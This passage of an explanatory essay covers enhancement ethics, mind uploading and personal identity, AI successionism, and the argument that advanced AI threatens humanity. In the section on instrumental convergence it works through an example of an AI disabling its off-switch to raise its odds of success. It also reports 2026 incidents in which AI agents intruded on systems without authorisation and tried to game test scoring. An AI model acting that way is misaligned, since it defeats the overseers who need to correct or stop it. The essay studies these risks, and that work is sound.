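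Kass also thinks that disgust can reveal a moral line that arguments miss. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a 1997 essay against human cloning, he wrote that in crucial cases "repugnance is the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He grants that revulsion is not an argument. Critics usually reply that disgust has often been wrong, as when it led people to condemn interracial marriage. According to Hughes, Kass opposed in vitro fertilisation, which is now routine. Familiarity doesn't prove that a practice is right, since people also get used to cruelty. Still, disgust is at most a reason to look for unnoticed harm, and it does not justify a ban if a careful search finds none.

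### Equal dignity

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that people have equal rights because they share a human essence, which he called Factor X. He feared that people who altered this essence would claim superior rights. If he is right, people who enhance themselves can seriously harm others, and morphological freedom doesn't protect them.

Healthy adults differ greatly in memory, strength and intelligence but have equal rights. A drug that took someone from the middle of the human range to the top would therefore not threaten anyone's dignity. Hughes would in any case base rights on personhood, whether or not the person has human DNA.

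The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted that posthumans might consider ordinary people fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might attack first. They proposed making heritable genetic modification a crime against humanity. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom agrees that either outcome would be an atrocity, but denies that genetic changes for better health, memory or longevity are likely to lead to either. Hughes worries more about the posthumans, who would at first be heavily outnumbered and need a liberal state to protect them.

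The transhumanists are convincing about small differences, but less so about a gap as wide as the one Kurzweil predicts, because equal rights depend partly on people needing one another's labour and being able to resist mistreatment. Posthumans who thought a million times as fast as ordinary people might need nothing from them and have no reason to fear them.

### Designed children

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas disputed the further premise that parents may enhance their children. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argued that people whose parents chose their genes may be unable to see their lives as entirely their own, because they cannot reject those genes as they could reject their parents' values. He also argued that the choice puts parents in a position over their children that the children can never reverse, so parent and child are no longer equals. Habermas made an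 exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that their child would consent.

A child whose genes are left to chance doesn't choose them either. Bostrom and Ord add that parents already influence their children's traits through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy and diet, and ask whether it would be better if parents had less influence. But Habermas is concerned with what parents intend as well as how much influence they have. His argument has some force against parents who try to produce a concert pianist, but much less against parents who want their daughter to have a good memory, which would help her in almost any life she chose.

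In *The Case against Perfection* (2004), the American political philosopher Michael Sandel argued that the main problem is the wish to master human nature, not consent. He thinks this wish makes people forget that their talents are partly gifts. Parents who remember this stay "open to the unbidden", willing to love a child whose qualities they did not choose. He also feared for solidarity, because successful people who see their talents as luck have a reason to share with others, and they might lose that reason if they came to see their talents as achievements.

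Sandel seems to pass the reversal test. As Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, he appears to think parents already control their children too much, so he is not defending the status quo. His argument is good advice to ambitious parents, who may already be making their children miserable with tutors and training schedules, but it is weaker as a case for a ban. Parents can give a child a better memory and still love whoever she becomes, just as they can send her to a good school without treating her as a project.

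### Radical enhancement

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but, in *Humanity's End* (2010), rejects radical enhancement, by which he means raising abilities far beyond what is now possible for people. He argues that the benefits of a small increase don't show that a very large one would be good. People value friendships, sports and works of art that suit creatures with roughly human abilities, and a being with a vastly greater mind might find them trivial. Such a being might be happy, but Agar thinks people have good reason not to want to become one.

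Bostrom had offered a possible answer based on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value. On this theory, something is valuable to a person if they would want to want it if they knew it perfectly and thought about it as clearly as possible. People could therefore already have reason to seek posthuman goods they cannot yet imagine. Bostrom and Ord compare radical enhancement to growing up, which changes a child profoundly without being bad for the child.

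The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because parents know what adult life is like and can judge that it is worth growing into, while nobody has that knowledge about posthuman life. Lewis's theory leaves open whether posthuman goods would be valuable or worthless to people living now. Bostrom recommends exploring in small steps, which would let people stop if Agar turned out to be right, but a sudden intelligence explosion might not give them time. It is also unclear whether a radically enhanced being would still be the same person, and uploading makes that question harder.

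### Unequal access

Critics object that enhancement is not a purely private choice, because if only rich people can afford it, they may use it to become richer and more powerful, which would harm everyone else. Hughes accepts this objection as a reason for public funding, and would include genetic enhancement in national health insurance. Bostrom and Ord apply the reversal test, asking whether the world would improve if wealthy people suffered slight brain damage. They also ask whether nobody should have learned to read in the centuries when only elites could. These are good questions for anyone who wants a ban, but literacy can spread from one person to another at little cost, whereas a company can keep the price of a patented therapy high for years.

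Universal access would create a different problem if people wanted enhancement only to get ahead of one another. Suppose that 200 people compete for 100 places at a medical school and a pill raises every score by ten points. The same 100 people get in, so the pill helps no one win a place. But if it also makes them better doctors, their patients benefit. Improvements in memory and intelligence probably bring both kinds of benefit, so a policy of universal access should be based on the benefits that do not cancel out.

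For Bostrom, the demand for wide access is also a reason to hurry, because 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman. That is about 55 million a year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. But he also calls protection against existential risk the one non-negotiable condition of the project, and speed can conflict with safety. Even if the technology would have prevented all those deaths, and only the lives of people now living count, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

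## Merging, uploading and replacement

Kurzweil expects people to keep up with superhuman AI by becoming partly artificial. Better medicine would keep them alive into the 2030s, when tiny robots would start to connect their brains to computers, and eventually most of their thinking would happen outside their heads. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, he has spent his career trying to correct the picture of AI as an external threat, like the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Merging with AI is a reassuring alternative only if people survive the process.

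### Living long enough

*Longevity escape velocity* is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year they live. A woman with ten years left would still have ten a year later. Below that point, medicine only delays death. If it adds back a fraction g of each year lived, ten years become 10/(1 − g), which is about 14 years if g is 0.3 and 100 years if g is 0.9. American life expectancy rose by about 0.3 years per year over the twentieth century, but much of that gain came from preventing childhood deaths, which doesn't extend the life of someone who is already seventy.

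In his 2024 book, Kurzweil puts escape velocity at 2030 and suggests that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). *Ray Kurzweil* quotes him later saying "around 2032". Living to 1,000 would take more than escape velocity, because people also die in accidents. For a 30-year-old to have an even chance of reaching 1,000, their annual risk of dying would have to stay near 0.07%, roughly that of a 20-year-old American today.

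He bases his optimism on AI. He told Science Friday that people had worked out the shapes of some 170,000 proteins before AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicted the shapes of 200 million in 2022. He also cites a drug that has cut his own cholesterol and an external artificial pancreas that manages his diabetes. But Bostrom pointed out that even cures for the most common fatal diseases would add only a few years. Escape velocity requires treatments that slow or reverse ageing itself, and doctors can only find out whether a drug does that by following patients for years. Such treatments would probably have to be in large trials already for a date of 2030 or 2032 to be right.

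### Nanobots and the implants of 2026

In the 2016 interview *The Conversation*, Kurzweil predicted that medical nanorobots, or nanobots, would wirelessly connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to the cloud in the 2030s. They would be like the blood-cell-sized ones he expects to scan the brain. In 2005 he also expected nanobots to provide virtual reality for all the senses and let people share one another's experiences.

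The brain implants of 2026 have a narrower purpose. Casey Harrell lost his speech to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that he can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch, because an implant from the BrainGate trial detects his attempts to speak and a computer says the words. The computer uses a version of his own voice (Cassella, 2026, *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*). Other paralysed patients have used implants to move a cursor or a robotic arm (Moran, 2026, *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*).

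Companies have reported similar results. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that the first participant in its trial had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren in a live phone call. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, released a video of Kenneth Shock, another ALS patient, speaking through its device. He trained the software by speaking aloud, then mouthing words silently, and finally without moving. The implant reads the brain regions that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords, although the headline of Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes the result as the arrival of telepathy. Neuralink had not yet published peer-reviewed data on the trial, according to Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*.

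These trials make it more plausible that computers can work closely with brains. They do not enhance healthy people, since even a perfect speech implant would only let someone speak as well as a healthy person already can. Kurzweil's merger also requires a computer to send ideas to the brain that the person experiences as their own. Nobody knows how to send a thought to the cortex, although cochlear implants can send sound to the auditory nerve.

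Neuralink's device has about a thousand electrodes, and the neocortex has roughly 16 billion neurons. Reaching one electrode per neuron by the end of 2039 would take 24 doublings, or one every six or seven months. One electrode per thousand neurons would take 14, or about one a year. Electronics has sometimes improved that fast, but surgeons have to place these electrodes in the brain, and regulators require trials before they approve a new device.

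### You 2

In *This is your brain on neural implants*, Kurzweil (2012) asks whether the person would still be there if engineers solved all of this. In his first thought experiment, someone scans your brain while you sleep and puts the information into an artificial body. The copy, "You 2", wakes up with your memories and likes its durable new body. Your friends are satisfied too. But if someone then offers to dispose of your old body, you will refuse. Kurzweil concludes that You 2 is conscious but not you.

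In Kurzweil's second thought experiment, surgeons replace a small part of your brain with a device that does the same job. You are still you, so you have another part replaced, and then another, until nothing biological is left. Kurzweil thinks you survive this because there was never a second person, yet the result is equivalent to You 2, the copy from the first experiment.

He has not always been comfortable with that answer. In Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he reasoned that if the copy is someone else, "gradual replacement also means the end of me". By 2012 he had decided that gradual replacement is no worse than what the body already does. Even long-lived neurons replace their molecules within about a month, so he concluded that a person must be a pattern that persists while its material changes, as a river does.

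Mind Matters (2025) objects that if identity were only a matter of patterns, copying would work as well as gradual replacement, because both preserve the pattern. This is right, but Kurzweil can answer that the pattern must also continue without a break, with each stage producing the next. The answer is reasonable, though it implies that a backup would not save anyone's life. If someone died in a crash and engineers restored them from a stored file, the result would be another You 2.

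### Chalmers on uploading

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks whether an upload would be conscious and, separately, whether it would be the same person. To address the first question, he imagines chips replacing neurons one at a time, each responding exactly as the neuron did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced, which he finds hard to believe, or fade gradually. If it faded, the person might lose all experience of colour while sincerely reporting that everything looked normal. Chalmers finds that implausible too, and concludes that consciousness probably remains throughout.

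People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by brain damage, for example, insist they can see. But their brains are malfunctioning, whereas in Chalmers's case everything still works. A more serious doubt is that he assumes a chip can reproduce everything that matters about a neuron, which no experiment has come close to testing on a whole brain.

He gives two arguments about identity, with opposite conclusions. In the first, a computer runs a copy of Dave's brain, and the original Dave is unharmed. Most people would say that the original is Dave and the copy, DigiDave, is not. Destroying the original does nothing to DigiDave, so it is hard to see how that could turn him into Dave. Destructive uploading therefore seems to kill the person being uploaded.

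Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single month seems to end his life, so he survives the whole process. If he survives a replacement that takes 100 months, he should also survive one that takes hours or seconds, or that happens all at once. Destructive uploading therefore seems to preserve people.

One of these arguments must fail. A pessimist can say that the intermediate stages carry a person from one body to another, which is close to Kurzweil's position. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but would hesitate before destructive uploading and thinks gradual uploading is the safest kind. In a 2009 survey he cites, professional philosophers were also divided over a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter, with 38% favouring the view that the traveller survives and 31% the view that the traveller dies.

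### Kurzweil's father and theories of identity

Kurzweil's father, Fredric, was a musician who died in 1970. Kurzweil has kept his father's letters and other papers and wants AI to use them to build a simulation of him. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* has a headline about resurrecting the dead. Whether a simulation could resurrect someone depends on what a person is.

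| | Neuron-by-neuron replacement | A copy made while the original lives | A simulation of Kurzweil's father |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychological continuity** | The person survives | Both qualify, so the theory needs a tie-break | He returns only if the records preserve enough of his mind |
| **Biological continuity** | The person dies when too little living brain remains | The original survives and the copy is someone else | He stays dead |
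| **Parfit's view** | What matters survives | What matters survives in both | Perhaps a little of what matters returns |

Psychological-continuity theories hold that people survive if later mental states grow out of their earlier ones in the right way, through memory, character and intention. Copying is a problem for these theories because two people cannot both be identical to one. Some philosophers add that continuity counts only if it doesn't branch, but then making You 2 would end your existence without physically affecting you. Others say that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, known as the closest continuer. On that view, whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether the biological Dave is still alive.

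The British philosopher Derek Parfit avoided the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by arguing that psychological connection matters, rather than identity. This connection can hold to two people at once and can be stronger or weaker. He thought there was no self beyond a body, a brain and a series of connected mental events. Once we know how those events are connected, there may be nothing further to find out about whether the upload is "really" Dave. On this view, dying while a copy lives on is about as good as surviving. Most people would still refuse to let someone dispose of their old body the next morning, but Parfit's view implies that much of their fear is a mistake.

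None of these views makes it easy to bring Fredric back. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence might reconstruct much of a person from letters, recordings and other people's memories, because human minds can vary only so much. But many different men could have written the same letters, so the simulation would be partly guesswork. Kurzweil's own view that You 2, a perfect copy of a living person, is someone else also raises a problem for the project. It implies that an imperfect copy of a dead man is someone else too, unless it matters that the original is no longer alive.

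A copy might still be worth having. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) argues that uploading preserves the type of person but not the particular individual, much as a novel survives in a reprint when one copy burns. That may satisfy someone who wants their work to continue, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to live to see the next century.

### Schneider's objection to merging

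The American philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that people who try to merge with AI may be ending their lives. If chips cannot support consciousness, replacing the brain regions responsible for it would leave a capable machine that isn't conscious, and the person's friends might never notice. She also argues that if a person is a pattern, as Kurzweil says, a large enough improvement destroys the pattern and so ends the person, even if the new mind is conscious and happy.

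Chalmers would reply that people can survive great changes if each step preserves most of their psychology. But if every upgrade keeps 99% of a person's memories and traits, about 37% remain after 100 upgrades and 1% after 460. On a continuity theory the result is still the same person, though for Parfit very little of what mattered would be left.

Schneider's objection applies to some implants more than others. An added memory device leaves the old brain in place, so even a biological theorist can accept it. The danger begins when the device replaces the brain, or when the person relies on it to survive the brain's death. Kurzweil's promise of escaping death through technology outside the body is therefore much less secure than his promise of a better memory.

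### Welcoming AI successors

Other writers think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace people who never merge with it. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots humanity's "mind children", heirs to its culture but not its genes. According to a 1995 *Wired* article about him, which is in Elon University's database of predictions, robots would match people by 2040 and then displace them as the dominant form of life. He expected the robots to love us, so he was not worried.

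Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, described succession in a February 2026 talk as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". In an interview with Patel, he gave four premises:

1. No government or organisation can impose one plan on the whole of humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on to build superintelligence.
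4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI or to augmented humans. The first premise is too weak to support this, because countries have sometimes restricted a technology without a world government. The fourth is plausible for the gap between humans and chimpanzees, but clever people often work for less clever ones. Even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason to welcome it, just as transhumanists do not welcome ageing, which has been inevitable so far.

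Sutton also thinks people could be proud of starting an age in which minds design other minds. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring. Patel accepted the four premises but replied that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody should want to hand them the future. He would at least try to give AIs good values, as parents do with children.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that if artificial creatures could have better lives with the resources humans use, people should "engineer our extinction" and make room for them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium on creating a "worthy successor", attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Attendance doesn't show agreement, and one speaker, a former congressman, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool. The computer scientist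 Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks few people favor replacement but that those who do have great influence.

### Torres's charge of extinction

*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) calls all of this "pro-extinctionism". It distinguishes *terminal extinction*, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from *final extinction*, in which it dies out without leaving successors. Someone who says that we must prevent human extinction may want to prevent only final extinction. For example, Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", so if an AI killed everyone and survived, humanity in his sense would still exist.

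The distinction is useful because it helps readers work out which meaning a writer intends, but Torres applies the charge too widely. Sam Altman signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading, which would not replace anyone else. Yudkowsky is on Torres's list because he said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get caring, joyful superintelligences. But he does not think it is the only way, and he wants to stop companies from building superintelligence now.

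Calling succession "extinction" also does not show that it would be bad. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so it would not be bad at all if it happened because everyone freely chose not to have children. On that view, how succession came about would matter more than the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*.

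### One future, judged differently

In one hypothetical future, no biological humans are left by 2200 and a trillion digital minds live around the Sun. If the minds began as human uploads, and psychological continuity is enough for survival, people have escaped disease and death. If survival requires a living brain, everyone who uploaded has died, including those who did so willingly. If the minds are AIs that were never human, no one survived as one of them under any theory of identity, and humanity is extinct except under the broad definition of the term.

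Most successionists would see no value in a future whose minds felt nothing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, AI successors are acceptable only if they are conscious, exist as separate individuals, and take an interest in art and science. Shiller's argument also depends on consciousness, because creatures without experiences cannot have better lives. Chalmers's neuron-replacement argument gives some reason to think that faithful copies of brains would be conscious. It gives much less reason to think that an AI trained on text would be, because such an AI has never had the organisation of a human brain.

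People who agreed about everything else might still disagree about consent. Adults could choose to upload themselves or to have no children, but they could not make either choice for their neighbours. If 99% of the world's eight billion people wanted to hand over to AI, 80 million would not. Russell (2024), in *AI*, tells those who would replace humanity that "we could take a vote on that". But even a large majority would have no right to kill the rest. Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary. But if succession is as inevitable as he thinks, people who refuse to join it can only hope that their successors leave them alone.

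## The case for presenting advanced AI as a threat to humanity

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted most of Kurzweil's forecast but feared the future that Kurzweil welcomed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a hotel bar in 1998, where he heard Kurzweil say that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out. One passage described people growing so dependent on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Its author, named on the next page, was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy hated to agree with him but thought that Kaczynski's crimes did not refute the reasoning.

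Joy had expected chips to stop improving around 2010, but advances in molecular electronics convinced him that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That would be enough, he wrote, to realise the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec. But he had spent his career trying to make software reliable, with limited success, and he doubted that anyone could safely design a successor to humanity. He worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots. All three could produce things that copy themselves and depended on knowledge more than on rare materials, so a small group might do damage that had once required a state.

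Joy quotes Kurzweil himself as believing that humanity has "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a risk of nearly 50%. The philosopher John Leslie, whom Joy also cites, put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more.

### Relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

Joy considered defensive shields and escape into space, but rejected both. He proposed "relinquishment", in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check for technologies with large commercial markets, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and report violations.

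The treaty is a weaker precedent than Joy believed. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. Armies also had little use for these weapons, whereas nearly every industry uses computers.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real and said he had helped to bring them to Joy's attention, but he objected to giving up whole fields. Nanotechnology, for example, is the result of thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller, so no one can simply cancel it. A ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists might end up with the only expertise, and deny treatments to people with cancer. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers give up particular designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He expected defences to keep pace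 with the remaining threats, as they had with computer viruses. He estimated that the harm from viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks.

The comparison with computer viruses is not very reassuring, because engineers improved their defences by surviving thousands of attacks. Kurzweil replied that people would respond much more vigorously to a deadly threat. They probably would, but that doesn't help if the first attack is the worst. Fine-grained relinquishment works best when engineers can remove a dangerous ability and keep the useful ones. That is difficult with general AI, because the same skill at planning and programming makes a system both useful and dangerous.

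Other critics objected to the very idea of choosing which technologies to develop. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, quoted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, said that people still can't tell whether cars have been good for society, so they can't judge technologies in advance. But people can refuse to risk extinction without knowing whether cars have been good overall. Max More's objection in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* is harder to answer. He argued that relinquishment needs the cooperation of every government, company and hidden group, and that forcing them to comply would itself create a "frightening dystopia".

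### The argument by its premises

Joy worried mostly about what people would do with dangerous technology, or let loose by accident. The argument that dominates today's debate is about what AI systems might do themselves. Bostrom gave its best-known statement in *Superintelligence* (2014), building on work by Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It has four premises:

1. People will probably build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
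2. High capability does not guarantee good aims.
3. Most aims are easier to achieve for a system that gains resources and avoids shutdown.
4. If people lose control of such a system, they may never regain it.

It follows that AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of control, unless developers find a reliable way to give these systems good aims or to restrain them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for the stronger conclusion that any superintelligence built with methods like today's will kill everyone. This conclusion requires a stronger version of each premise.

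### Will people build such systems?

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that this dispute is less technical than it looks. People's positions depend on whether they think intelligence needs a biological brain, how far ahead they think anyone can predict, and whether they expect progress to continue on its present course. An engineer who knows exactly how current AI works has no special authority on these questions. The paper also distinguishes writers such as Kurzweil, who treat a transformation of society as inevitable, from those such as Bostrom, who treat it as likely.

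The case for a warning requires only that superhuman AI is reasonably likely, just as a family can have good reason to insure a house that will probably never burn down. Results in mathematics and programming since 2025 make superhuman AI more credible, but they don't show how far beyond human ability AI will progress. People who regard AI as an ordinary technology expect its effects to remain manageable.

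### Would its aims be good?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. His example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it converts everything within reach into paperclips or the means of making them.

A sufficiently intelligent being could understand what people value without caring about it, as successful swindlers do, so it is a weak reply to say that such a being would recognise what is right. A better reply is that the thesis is only about what is possible, which isn't enough for a forecast of what is likely. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, and developers then train them to be helpful, so the models' aims may turn out to be close to human ones.

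Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and because sweet food was a good source of energy in their environment, people evolved a taste for sweetness. They now satisfy it with sucralose, which provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a company that rewards an AI for approved behaviour will similarly get a tangle of drives that happened to produce that behaviour in training. With more power and more options, the system could satisfy those drives in ways nobody approved. Engineers can't identify the drives beforehand, because they build the system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, rather than by writing its rules.

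The analogy is limited because natural selection has no foresight, while developers choose the training material, examine the result and train again. But their tests can miss problems, and models can sometimes detect a test. So far, training seems to give AI systems roughly the intended aims most of the time, with exceptions that developers fail to predict. This is much better than Yudkowsky and Soares's account suggests, but it may not be good enough for a system that could do irreparable harm.

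### Why shutdown and resources matter

The third premise, *instrumental convergence*, is that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the switch raises that to 90%. A system that always picks the option most likely to succeed will disable the switch, whether its task is to cure a disease or to make paperclips.

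Yann LeCun has long objected that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution and that machines have no reason to share it. The example counters this objection, because the system in it has no urges and only compares two probabilities. Developers might prevent the problem by penalising the system for touching the switch. If it scores one point for completing the task and loses more than 0.18 points for touching the switch, it will score higher on average by leaving the switch alone. The danger is then that training fails to instil the penalty, or that the system finds a way to stay on that the penalty doesn't cover.

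Modest tasks also give an AI little reason to seize anything, since a program that books flights gains nothing by controlling a power station. More ambitious tasks give it more reason, and companies want to sell AI for very ambitious tasks.

### Could people recover from a failure?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch. Developers can practise on weak systems, but they will not know whether their methods work on a system able to defeat them until they have built one.

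Critics reply that AI will improve in steps, that each step will reveal faults in time to fix them, and that people can use trusted AI systems to watch the others. This plan is sensible, but it works better the more slowly AI improves, and a rapid intelligence explosion would leave few steps to learn from.

Extinction is also hard to bring about, because people live in every climate and many live far from any city. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations from them, and existential outcomes, and finds the most uncertainty in the transition to permanent outcomes. But people could permanently lose control without anyone being killed. As in Kaczynski's passage, they could hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until they no longer understand the systems that keep them alive. David Krueger, who runs the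 nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people increasingly delegate even decisions about whom to kill in a war.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith showed in 2021 how premises like these can yield a number. He split the argument into six steps, estimated the probability of each given the ones before, and multiplied:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

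"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", by Joseph Carlsmith, multiplies six probability estimates to reach about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. This method makes disagreements easy to find, but small errors in the estimates build up. If every estimate were ten percentage points lower, the product would be 1.6%. If each were ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, it would be about 13%.

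### The incidents of 2026

Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems without authorisation in the months before October. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, these events brought the "doomers" back to prominence after they had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years.

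People who fear extinction see the incidents as small-scale examples of the predicted problem. Developers gave the agents a goal, the agents pursued it by forbidden means, and in OpenAI's case the researchers running the test did not notice. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

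Sceptics see a failure of computer security, in which people set the tasks, gave the agents too much freedom and then stopped them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* says that, according to outside investigators, most of the agents in the OpenAI case were trying to learn how a test was scored so that they could game it, which is far from a bid for power.

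Both accounts fit the facts. The incidents are good evidence that capable systems sometimes pursue a goal by means their developers never approved, which supports the premises about aims and instrumental convergence. But people recovered from these failures, so the incidents offer little evidence that recovery would be impossible. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and fears extinction from later systems, says that "the risk from present models is low", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

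### What experts say about the risk

The largest body of evidence on expert opinion comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected the newest responses in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate the incidents. One question asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, which is higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

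In the 2023 survey, the median had been 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of that survey's respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

About 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Staff at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some asked people to assume there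 would be superhuman machines. The objection is fair for those questions, but the extinction question mentions only "future AI advances".

Other estimates differ widely, partly because they cover different events. The table adds forecasts from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament and personal estimates collected in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
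|---|---|---|
| **AI researchers, December 2024 (median)** | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline |
| **AI experts in the 2022 tournament (median)** | 3% | Extinction by 2100 |
| **Superforecasters in the same tournament (median)** | 0.38% | Extinction by 2100 |
| **Evan Hubinger, Anthropic** | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| **Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind** | About 50% | Extinction, no deadline given |
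| **Marcus Williams, OpenAI** | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

The individuals in the bottom rows spoke up because they were alarmed, so their views are weak evidence of what their colleagues think. Geoffrey Hinton has called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 models. Their agreement with the researchers is not independent evidence, because the models learned from what people had written about the subject.

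Surveys of "catastrophe" can also sound more alarming than they are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

Despite high estimates of extinction risk, researchers don't agree on a remedy or put extinction first. In the 2024 survey, 34% said faster progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% preferred slower progress. 83% named AI that makes false information easier to spread as a cause of serious concern, while fewer than half named powerful AI with badly set goals.

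### When a warning is worth its cost

Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on more than whether it is true, so one that is probably false can still be worth giving. Doctors order biopsies for lumps that usually turn out to be harmless, because a biopsy does little harm and a missed cancer may be fatal.

If a warning does harm C and would prevent a loss L, it is worth issuing when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. C includes everything people give up by heeding the warning and the trust lost if it is a false alarm. If the warning has only a probability q of working, the threshold rises to C/(qL).

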